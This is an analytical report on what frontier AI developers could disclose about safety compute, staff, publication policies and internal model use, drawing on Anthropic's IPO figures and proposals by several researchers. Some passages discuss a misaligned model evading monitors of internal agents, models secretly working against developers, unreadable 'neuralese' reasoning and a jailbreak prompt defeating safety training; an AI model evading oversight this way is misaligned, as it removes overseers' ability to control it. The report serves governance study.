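Other things also change the compute share. A developer that spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on pay and other costs has a compute share of 75 per cent. If chip prices then fall by a fifth, the compute bill drops to $4.8 billion and the share to 71 per cent, though the same people are doing the same work. Chan and colleagues add that waste or a bigger training run would push the share up. If researchers receive part of their pay in company stock, a rising valuation can make labour look more expensive even when the developer has hired no one.

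Anthropic's prospectus gives outsiders more to work with than any earlier statement of its finances. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes a 335-page document, in which the bill for compute and infrastructure comes to $8.95 billion for the first six months of 2026, nearly four times as much as in the same months of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divides the bill by use, partly by estimate:

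| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The share in the last row rose from about half of the bill to about two-thirds. It is what remains after subtracting the other uses, so it includes all use of Claude by Anthropic's staff, whether for research or not. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared across all workloads and does not disclose how it decides the split.

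The table has no row for safety. Multiplying the $5.93 billion by the 6 per cent safety share that Anthropic published in September gives about $360 million for the half-year, but this estimate is unreliable. The 6 per cent comes from one week in July, after the half-year had ended, and the $5.93 billion covers more than research. The estimate also leaves out safety researchers' pay, which may be a large part of the cost of safety work.

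Outsiders can't calculate Chan and colleagues' ratio from company-wide totals either. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses for 2025, or 58 per cent. For the first half of 2026, revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million imply expenses of about $17 billion, of which compute was 53 per cent. Compute's share fell while, by Anthropic's own index, AI was taking over much more of the research. Sales and marketing costs had risen sixteenfold in a year, which helped to lower that share regardless of any change in research. This is why Chan and colleagues confine their measure to research.

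The prospectus also shows future spending commitments, which a yearly return would miss. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments for computing, not counting equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026. Under several of the largest contracts, it owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. A developer in that position has a reason to keep its chips busy, which could make slowing down more expensive. But it could use the chips to serve customers instead of for research, and Anthropic reports that customers want more computing than it can supply.

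Financial accounts are stronger evidence than the other figures in this section, because accountants audit a company's annual statements and investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. But few frontier developers publish comparable accounts. OpenAI has postponed its share sale until 2027, and Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose accounts cover a much bigger business.

### How a developer divides its research compute

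Chan and colleagues propose that developers break down their compute use by activity. The categories are pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text and other data; mid-training and post-training, which refine the model; evaluation; experiments; internal inference (running models for the company's own staff and agents); and deployment to customers. Developers should already have most of the data, since chips are expensive and a large training run needs months of planning and reserved hardware. They would still need to label it, perhaps with software that tags each job when someone submits it to the cluster.

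Those categories do not include safety. A safety team's work might fall under post-training, evaluation or experiments, depending on the task, so a developer could publish the whole breakdown without revealing how much went to safety. To declare that amount, it also has to label each job by purpose.

Developers can't just add up the hours each job uses, because an hour on one chip is not equal to an hour on another. Anthropic uses four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If safety teams tend to get the older chips, a count of raw hours would overstate their share of compute. Dean and Larsen's proposal for slowing AI development, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), would have developers convert everything into one standard unit and publish the conversion ratios. They would also estimate how much compute sits idle, such as spare machines and new racks not yet in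 use.

Anthropic's compute figures from September 2026 are labelled by purpose. The 6 per cent that went to safety work covers a single week, 13 to 20 July. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developer intended), interpretability (working out what is going on inside a model) and evaluation tests as examples of such work. The 12 per cent figure is a share of a smaller total, the research compute that AI agents directed. The two figures are separate measurements, so the press accounts that mistook safety work for monitoring were also wrong to present them as a range.

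The two shares limit how much research compute the agents could have directed. If they directed a fraction *a* of it, their safety work took up 0.12 × *a* of all research compute, which can't have exceeded the total for safety, 0.06. So *a* was at most about one half, provided that Anthropic applied the same labels in both cases and counted the agents' compute within the total. If *a* was a quarter, the agents' safety work took 3 per cent of all research compute, which leaves 3 per cent spread over the remaining three-quarters, a rate of 4 per cent. Safety took a larger share of the compute the agents directed than of the rest, possibly because safety experiments tend to be small, while people still launch the enormous training runs. The 26 per cent figure can't be used for *a*, because it is a share of work, not of computing power, and comes from August.

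Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 40 for research and 60 for customers. If 6 per cent of research compute goes to safety, safety gets 2.4 units, or 2.4 per cent of the company's total compute. Suppose the company also spends 2 units testing new models before release and labels this as capabilities research. Relabelling that work as safety would raise the safety share of research compute from 6 to 11 per cent, or 4.4 units, without any extra experiments. The following year, research grows to 80 units and safety, still counted without the testing, grows to 3.2. Safety researchers now have a third more compute than before, but their share has fallen from 6 per cent to 4. The absolute amount matters more for judging whether they have enough compute to do their work, while the share is better evidence of the company's priorities, so a declaration ought to include both.

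One reason Anthropic gives for publishing compute figures is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. That is plausible for total compute, since chips and electricity leave records such as invoices, but less so for the purpose of each job, which someone has to judge.

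Chan and colleagues rate the division of compute as highly sensitive because it shows a company's resources relative to its rivals' and how productive its research is. Many developers stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024, but rivals already have a fair idea of one another's total compute. A researcher at Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic has now published a safety share and a total compute bill.

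Anthropic was much more guarded about what the compute achieves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Judging by this one company, a developer can safely publish a coarse percentage but will keep secret which experiments are succeeding.

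### What counts as safety research

Every safety figure above depends on what the developer counts as safety research, and people have defined it very differently. In 2024 Semafor reported on a study by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which put safety at 2 per cent of all AI research. The share was 5 per cent for the 172,621 papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, and 1 per cent for China. The Georgetown researchers used a broad definition that went beyond existential risks. They counted a paper if experts would consider it highly relevant to safety, which required some judgement. A narrower definition would have given smaller shares. The researchers counted only papers, so they missed any work that companies kept private.

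Companies can argue for a much broader definition of safety work. Semafor noted that they might say safety is built into everything they do, or that researchers must build advanced AI to learn how to protect against it. Both arguments contain some truth. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and also easier to sell, and safety researchers do need capable models to study. But if a developer may count all such work as safety, it can report almost any safety share it likes.

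By contrast, writers who want to slow AI development favour a broad definition of capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to escape it, and that experts would mostly apply in the same way. They reject the simplest option, counting everything an AI company does, because it would leave developers no compute for safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads knowledge of what the models can do. They accept that the boundary is fuzzy, and would rather label harmless work as capabilities research than let work that speeds up AI pass as something else. They care little about how activities that use very little compute are classified.

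Dean and Larsen apply a similar rule. They count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety. In their hypothetical disclosure, 64 per cent of all compute goes to capabilities research, 4 per cent to other research, 4 per cent to automatic monitors that look for misuse, and 7 per cent sits idle. The rest serves customers. The 4 per cent for other research is 5.9 per cent of research compute, almost exactly the 6 per cent Anthropic published. However, "other research" means research with minimal effects on capabilities, which is not necessarily safety research. The misuse monitors have their own category, so it would be a mistake to read Anthropic's 6 per cent as compute used for monitoring.

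A strict rule suits a cap on capabilities research, where the danger is that companies will classify capabilities work as safety work. It is less fair as a measure of safety effort. A developer that made its main training process much safer might get no credit for it, while one that ran a small, separate safety project alongside a reckless training run would. Anthropic's rule for mixed work is strict in the same way. A developer could avoid choosing a rule by declaring three amounts: work that serves only safety, work that serves both, and the rest. Readers could then apply whichever rule they preferred. The developer would still have to decide which projects serve both, and most of the disagreement would be about that.

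Dean and Larsen suggest a way for readers to judge the labels for themselves. Every two weeks or so, a developer would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities research, chosen at random but weighted towards those using more compute. Readers could then object to specific projects they thought were really capabilities research. The descriptions would also regularly show rivals what the company's safety researchers were working on.

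## What could a developer declare about its research scope and publication policy?

Figures on staff and computing power show how much research a developer does, but not what it studies or what happens to its findings. Declarations of research scope and publication policy could provide that information, but they would mostly be in words rather than numbers, so a developer could more easily be vague.

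### Lines of research pursued and ruled out

A list of research subjects alone is nearly useless, because every frontier developer could truthfully list reasoning, coding, alignment and interpretability. A declaration is more useful when it covers matters on which developers differ, such as whether they are trying to automate their own research. Declaring which research the developer has ruled out is even more informative, because ruling it out may mean giving up a commercial advantage.

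A current example is "neuralese", a nickname for reasoning that a model does in internal numbers, which people can't read. Many models now reason in writing before they answer, and safety researchers read this chain of thought for signs of unwanted behaviour. Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, backed a proposal to avoid neuralese. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, he put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 per cent and ranked the proposal among the best things the industry could do to lower it.

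A developer could declare that none of its current training runs produces a model that reasons in this way. The statement would have to cover small experiments as well as products. It would also have to explain how the developer treats borderline cases, such as a model that writes readable notes but does most of its reasoning elsewhere. It would need a date too, because the statement could be true when published and the developer could change its plans a month later.

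Developers also guard model design most closely. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. The three, who had been warning colleagues about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand, dispute OpenAI's account. OpenAI says that they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns.

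Under Anthropic's rules, staff should share information with the METR evaluators working inside the company, except in certain categories, including model architectures. A developer would reveal much less by ruling out one kind of design than by describing the designs it uses. But an evaluator who can't discuss architecture with the staff would struggle to confirm such a declaration.

### Planned training runs

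At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their most capable models before and during training, "as appropriate", and to be open about how they did it. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists eight things a company could share before a large run starts:

- when training should begin and end
- how much computing power it should use
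- what is in the training data, including any biological sequences
- how capable the model should be, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
- how the company will watch for dangerous abilities during the run
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it, its size and its main energy source
- physical, personnel and cyber security
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

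Readers can check several of these items against one another. Suppose a developer declares a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together the chips perform 10²⁰ operations a second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run can't exceed roughly 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer has declared 3 × 10²⁷, the run must last longer or use more chips than declared. If it has declared 2 × 10²⁶, about a quarter of the maximum, readers can ask what the chips will be doing the rest of the time.

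The same comparison can include expected capability, because researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. Belfield suggests that outsiders can have more confidence in figures that are consistent with each other and should question those that aren't. Capability is the least precise part of the check because, as he accepts, scaling laws are inexact and training can produce unexpected results.

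He thinks the burden would be small because companies already hold all this information. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. A start date, a compute figure or a description of the data could help rivals work out a product's release date, cost or quality. He would have the company tell the public only whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and give its government the details. He is less worried about revealing the location of a cluster, since the largest are becoming hard to hide. The names of the testers and the time they will have are probably the least sensitive item, because companies tend to publish this after training. Publishing it beforehand would let readers compare the plan with what happened.

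For most of the list, though, Belfield concludes only that someone must weigh the drawbacks against the benefits. Under a voluntary scheme, the company makes that judgment, and it bears the commercial cost while most of the benefit goes to other people. When he drafted the paper, an American executive order required developers to report large training runs to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

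### Models at work inside the company

Charnock and colleagues cover models already in use inside a company, whether or not customers can use them too. Their disclosure table has fifteen questions in four categories, condensed here with the benefits and risks they discuss.

| Category | Example disclosures | Main benefit | Main risk | Public summary | Confidential detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
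| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on a few research benchmarks; share of internal computing they use | Shows how risky the models may be and how fast hidden progress is | Rivals learn about strategy or a coming model and speed up | Rounded or normalised figures; model family after a short delay | Model family at once; exact compute figures |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models run without human steering; share of training-pipeline changes a human expert reviews | Shows how far an accident could spread | Exposes working methods; attracts criticism if oversight is thin | Broad uses, such as coding help | Which pipelines the models work on, and with how much autonomy |
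| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; how the company tries to defeat them; scores on tests for misaligned behaviour | Outside experts can spot weaknesses | Helps attackers, or a misaligned model, get round the controls | Training methods and a general account of safeguards | Workings of the monitors and results of attacks on them |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; staff rules; who has access; planned responses to bad behaviour; how the rules change | Shows whether the company has planned for serious misuse or loss of control | Reveals poor internal processes | Outline of the rules | Which employees have access; details of audits |

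A developer would state the limits on its models in the governance row. Charnock and colleagues' examples of prohibited uses include putting code into live systems without a human, reading customer data unsupervised, and altering the model's own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). A list of prohibitions would be more useful with a record of how often models broke them. The table has no entry for this, although Charnock and colleagues recognise in the accompanying discussion that information about recent incidents would help outsiders judge how common and serious they are.

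Public disclosure can also make a company's conduct worse. A company that must publish its findings has a reason to investigate less thoroughly, and it may point to a competitor's weaker rules as proof that its own are good enough. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers could keep their findings confidential to make companies more open with them. That would probably work, but it would also remove the public embarrassment that might have pushed the company to improve.

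Charnock and colleagues single out four disclosures as valuable and cheap:

- the worrying behaviours a company monitors for, and its planned response
- how far internal models' abilities have moved beyond those of public models
- the safeguards in place
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how

One proposal is for developers to report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. Companies could instead add a section to the document that accompanies each new model, but this might leave out internal work unconnected to any release.

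They acknowledge that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could be used against them later. As with the Soviet returns, though, that can happen only if contrary evidence emerges.

### Who should receive the details

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts with who would receive the information a developer reports. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors also worked, so the proposal partly reflects what people inside a developer thought feasible.

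Under their scheme, only governments would receive information on development and deployment, such as a model's architecture, training data, training objectives and upcoming runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information on risks, harms and safeguards, including safety test results, accidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities, and security standards. A report of a hazardous incident, for example, would describe what happened without revealing how the developer trained the model. The general public is not among the recipients.

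A developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own, which would discourage free-riding. The arrangement resembles the exchange of forms under the Biological Weapons Convention, except that companies would share accidents and test results rather than a full account of their research. Kolt and colleagues admit that the boundary between safety and capability information is blurred, because an alignment technique is both a safeguard and part of what makes a model capable.

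Governments could receive reports that name the company, while other developers and experts receive them without the name, to protect the company's reputation. Kolt and colleagues warn that readers might still identify the company from the tests it had run. This would probably happen often, since only about a dozen companies are near the frontier.

They also say a government agency would need to be able to keep secrets, understand the material, act on it and remain impartial, though no single agency need receive everything. Developers might deliberately misreport, and a duty to disclose test results might discourage some from testing rigorously. Under a voluntary scheme, one remedy would be for companies to put down a deposit and recover it gradually as they took part in good faith. With legislation, the remedies would be penalties for misreporting and legal protection for companies that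 report honestly.

### What a publication policy would state

A publication policy should cover who approves a paper and whether the researcher can appeal, which subjects the company holds back, and how long it can delay a paper. It should also state whether researchers may publish results that make the company's products look bad, and what staff may say after they leave.

Such rules are easier to judge if the developer also publishes numbers. Suppose its researchers submit 120 papers for internal review in a year. The company clears 90 within a month, delays 18 by an average of four months and withholds 12, of which seven could help attackers, four contain commercial secrets and one has a legal problem. Readers would learn that commercial secrecy accounted for a third of the withheld papers. They wouldn't learn about papers that researchers never wrote because they expected a refusal. Companies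 are also unlikely to have a category for embarrassing papers, so these would be counted under another heading.

A declaration needs its most exact wording on what staff may say after leaving. In October 2026 Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, two researchers who had resigned from Google DeepMind in Britain over the company's military work, drew attention to a contract clause that barred them from criticising Google for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive then told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. In early November a spokesperson said that contracts for new hires no longer included the restriction, but existing contracts stayed as they were.

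Some contracts ban former staff from criticising the company. A useful declaration would quote the clause and state how many current and former employees it covers. Without those details, Google could have declared, accurately, that its new contracts let former staff criticise the company, while many people with criticisms remained on the old terms. British law already voids such a clause where it would prevent certain public-interest disclosures, including those about dangers to health and safety. One employee thought the ban was probably unenforceable and existed to intimidate people. OpenAI had used restrictive exit agreements since at least 2019, and they became public only after a departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign.

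### How developers have handled publication

In 2019, OpenAI came close to a public release policy for a single model. In February it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's later account, the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI adopted the idea of a "staged release" only in May, so the policy came after the decision to withhold the larger versions.

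Research published during the delay gave some support to OpenAI's caution. The company's August update cites work by Cornell researchers in which 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had helped select the GPT-2 samples, so the model might have done worse unaided. By the time of that update, however, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

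CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, records that many people thought OpenAI was damaging academic openness and making its work harder to verify, while people in AI policy were largely positive. OpenAI later cited minimal evidence of misuse among its reasons for releasing the larger models. But that doesn't show the delay was unnecessary, because the public didn't have the strongest version for most of the period. The publication policy was unusually open, in that OpenAI announced what it was withholding, gave a reason and reported what it had learned.

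Google DeepMind's publication rules became public through the press in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its internal review. The report drew on seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) says the changes included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that researchers could not publish comparisons that put the company's Gemini models in a bad light, and that the company sometimes blocked papers exposing weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile.

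The three articles share one original source, so they don't corroborate one another. But DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, while insisting that it was still committed to publishing. Nolan also reports that the policy may have made it harder for the company to hire and keep staff. Data from the firm Zeki suggest that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the spring of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder partly links this drop to the publication rules. Rivals were also offering very high pay and valuable shares, so the figures can't show how much the rules contributed.

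There were similar complaints at OpenAI about economic research. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what he could publish. In his farewell message, he described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED, which broke the story, reported that at least one other member of his team had left. Its sources believed that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on harms such as job losses.

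*OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* (Landymore) describes a memo in which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, urged the company to "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects. Kwon argued that a company that puts AI into the world is "expected to take agency for the outcomes". OpenAI denied suppressing research and said that its economic work had expanded. That work could have expanded even if OpenAI did suppress some research, since a team can publish more papers overall but fewer unwelcome ones.

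According to Fortune (2024), Sam Altman had already rebuked an OpenAI board member, Helen Toner, in 2023 over a safety paper she had co-written that implicitly criticised the company. When Miles Brundage, who had led policy research, left in October 2024, he said it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. OpenAI has since launched a programme to support outside economists, which Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses* describes as a way to encourage independent research. The research's independence will depend on what data the economists get and who, if anyone, must approve their findings.

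The most precise publication rules released so far apply to outsiders. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements for staff from four organisations to assess its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether the models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

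Even good publication terms are of little use if evaluators don't see enough to reach a conclusion. By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI confined the assessment to part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, accused Meinke of misrepresenting the offer and said that Apollo could request more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI turned down. Apollo's terms cover only Apollo's reports, and OpenAI's framework for reporting misbehaving models covers incidents, so outsiders can't learn from either what OpenAI's own researchers may publish.

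### When secrecy protects people and when it hides bad news

Some findings are dangerous to publish. A paper showing how a model helped to design a pathogen could help someone repeat the work. A full description of the monitor that watches a company's AI agents could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it, since models learn from public text and can search it. A more efficient training method could let every developer build powerful models sooner, including careless ones.

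A policy of withholding "security-sensitive findings" can also suppress bad news. Suppose researchers find a prompt that makes their company's model ignore its safety training nine times out of ten. The policy would let the company withhold both the prompt, which would help attackers, and the failure rate, which would mainly embarrass the company. Under a narrower policy, the company would withhold the prompt until engineers had fixed the flaw, and publish the failure rate and the date of the fix. Similarly, software security researchers often give a company a fixed period to repair a flaw before they release the details.

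Publishing a result while withholding the method doesn't always stop others from reproducing the work. Rivals can learn that a technique is worth trying just from hearing that it works, and announcing a new model can prompt others to replicate it, as happened with GPT-2. In such cases, a developer could tell its government the result and publish only that it had withheld something and why.

The safety argument for withholding is much weaker for some of the papers in dispute. A study of job losses gives an attacker nothing to use, and a comparison in which a rival's model beats Gemini usually doesn't either. Companies may have commercial reasons to hold such work back, and they are entitled to some secrets, but a declared policy should label those reasons as commercial.

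### What paper counts can show

Outsiders can count the papers a developer publishes. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares generative AI research by companies and universities. After adjusting for shared authorship, it counts 969 papers from Google DeepMind (including the rest of Google), 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic. These totals cover all generative AI research, not just safety. Google's papers had 69,453 citations, about 72 each. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic and OpenAI had the most citations, followed by Google DeepMind, and all three were far ahead of leading universities.

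The study also found some evidence that companies published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. The fall came before the Financial Times report, but it fits ITdaily's account, which traces the change in policy to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, another Google research group. Researchers moving to product work could also have caused the fall.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorts safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 into types of work. It counts a paper if it appeared on the company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. A paper led by a university student with five company co-authors therefore counts only if the company posted it. The study leaves out Google Brain before its merger with DeepMind in April 2023 but includes papers by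 its staff afterwards, so Google DeepMind's total could rise without anyone doing more safety research.

A count of published papers gives a short note the same weight as a year's work by twenty people. It also leaves out the most useful comparison, the number of papers the researchers wanted to publish, which only the company has.

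## What would outsiders infer about risk, and how would rivals respond?

Outsiders couldn't learn how much risk a developer accepts from its declarations alone, even if these were complete and truthful. They would have to infer it from staff numbers, compute shares and policy statements, none of which measures risk directly. Suppose a developer truthfully declares that safety work took 6 per cent of its research compute last quarter. To judge how much risk it accepts, a reader also needs to know what the safety teams learned, whether the company changed its models as a result, how dangerous the models would otherwise have been, and what the company gave up by using that compute for safety.

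The company could also have reached 6 per cent for reasons that have little to do with fear of catastrophe. Banks may refuse to buy a model that leaks customer data, so the company pays for research on leaks. A regulator may require certain tests. Or the company may have finished a huge training run the quarter before, which would give safety a larger share of a smaller total.

A figure is strong evidence of caution only if careless developers rarely report it. Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be cautious or careless, and that 70 per cent of cautious developers and 50 per cent of careless ones spend more than 5 per cent of their research compute on safety. Learning that the developer spends this much should raise the reader's estimate that it is cautious only from 50 to 58 per cent. Suppose instead that 40 per cent of cautious developers, but only 5 per cent of careless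 ones, have delayed a profitable release by several months because of a worrying test result. Learning of such a delay should raise the estimate from 50 to 89 per cent. Most figures on staff and compute are more like the first example, because a careless company has many ordinary reasons to employ safety researchers.

Some items, such as how long internal models work without human direction, relate to the danger rather than to the effort made to reduce it. Charnock and colleagues point out that if an internal model is a variant of a public one, outsiders can infer what safety training it probably had. A reader needs both kinds of information, because a safety budget that is adequate for a harmless model may be too small for a dangerous one.

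### Why levels mislead and trends help

In the invented example below, developer A is a quarter of the size of developer B, and both double their research in a year.

| | A, year 1 | B, year 1 | A, year 2 | B, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute, in units | 100 | 400 | 200 | 800 |
| Spent on safety | 6 | 12 | 8 | 40 |
| Safety share | 6% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Other research per unit of safety | 16 | 32 | 24 | 19 |

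In the first year B does twice as much safety work as A, but its other research exceeds its safety work by about 32 to 1, against 16 to 1 for A. Which developer looks more careful depends on whether the safety work needed grows with a developer's other research. If finding out how to keep a model honest takes about 10 units of safety work, whatever the size of the company, B does enough and A doesn't. If each new model brings its own problems, so that every 100 units of other research create a need for 5 units of safety work, A needs 4.7 units and has 6, while B needs 19.4 and has 12. Both assumptions are plausible, and nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

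By the second year, A has increased its safety work by a third but doubled its other research, while B has more than tripled its safety work. A reader who ranked the two by safety share in the first year would have put A ahead shortly before B overtook it.

Trends are also less affected by disagreement about definitions. Suppose a company counts so much mixed work as safety that its published share is always two and a half times the strict figure. If it reports 10 per cent one year and 7.5 per cent the next, the strict figures are 4 per cent and 3 per cent. A reader who relied on the published figures would be badly wrong about the level but right that the share had fallen by a quarter. This works only while the company's definition stays the same, so a declaration should restate earlier years whenever the definition changes.

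Two data points are not enough to show a trend. One big training run can halve the safety share for a quarter without any change in the safety teams' work. A company that chooses when to publish can also wait for a good quarter, which a fixed reporting date would prevent.

### Figures in combination

Chan and colleagues say their fourteen measurements are most useful in combination, because no single one tracks automation or its effects perfectly. Their example is a company that uses AI for more of its important decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated research. Either change alone might be harmless, but together they suggest that errors could be reaching important decisions.

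They offer a useful way to think about such pairs: the oversight gap, or the difference between how much checking a company's research needs and how much it gets. Faster work, more errors and higher stakes all increase the need. Having fewer people reduces the capacity to check, although a company with plenty of reviewers may still not use them. Falling headcount alongside rising model autonomy would therefore be worrying, because there would be more to check and fewer people to do it.

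The table applies the same reasoning to pairs of declared items. The readings are inferences, except for the oversight gap and the pair in the third row.

| Two changes over a year | Worrying reading | Harmless reading | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer researchers; models work longer unsupervised | People check less of the work | Better monitoring tools let fewer people check more | The share of changes a person reviews, and defects found later |
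| More research spending; fewer papers | The company is hiding findings | The extra money went on one large training run | Papers submitted for approval and papers approved |
| More AI in major decisions; more defects in AI work | Bad work is shaping the company's plans | The company has become better at finding defects | Defect rates for work that got the same level of review |
| Steady number of safety staff; more departures from safety teams | New recruits are replacing experienced critics | Rivals are offering more money to everyone | The departure rate for other researchers |

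A company could honestly offer any of the harmless readings in its defence, and in each row a further figure would test that reading. This is a reason for companies to declare a few related items regularly rather than one impressive number. A company that publishes only the more flattering of two related figures can mislead readers without saying anything false.

### How the AI Safety Index grades answers and silence

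The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most prominent attempt to turn public information about developers into judgements. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's fourth edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute converted the grades to points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the areas.

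Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. OpenAI was 0.02 points short of a C+, and one sentence in the report gives it a C+ by mistake. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The scores are more informative than the letter grades, but neither has a margin of error, and the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

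Five companies returned the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Returning it counts as an indicator, whatever the answers. That indicator would make up one-sixtieth of the overall score if the experts weighted everything equally, but they were free to choose their own weights.

Silence on other subjects can lower a company's grade far more. In risk assessment, four companies failed because they offered the experts little or nothing to assess. In governance, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all failed, though the experts disagreed about what their silence meant. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reports of these companies punishing whistleblowers. The institute concedes that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose.

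The survey question closest to the personnel declarations described earlier covers each safety team's name, purpose and approximate number of full-time technical staff. Z.ai was the only company to give a headcount, "10+", for a team working on immediate product safety. OpenAI named two leaders and eight areas of work, and Anthropic listed several teams with links. The experts gave Z.ai a little credit for having a dedicated team, which helped it get a D- for its safety framework even though it hasn't published one. Alibaba Cloud, which didn't return the survey, got the same credit and the same grade.

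Frank answers also gave the experts material for criticism. OpenAI said that outside testers finished testing its latest model only after it had been used widely inside the company. The experts objected that this left the period of internal use largely unexamined, and the report tells OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use beforehand. OpenAI still led that area, so the answer can't have hurt it much. But a company that expected harsher treatment would be better off leaving the question blank. A reader who wants more declarations should treat a missing figure at least as severely as a bad one.

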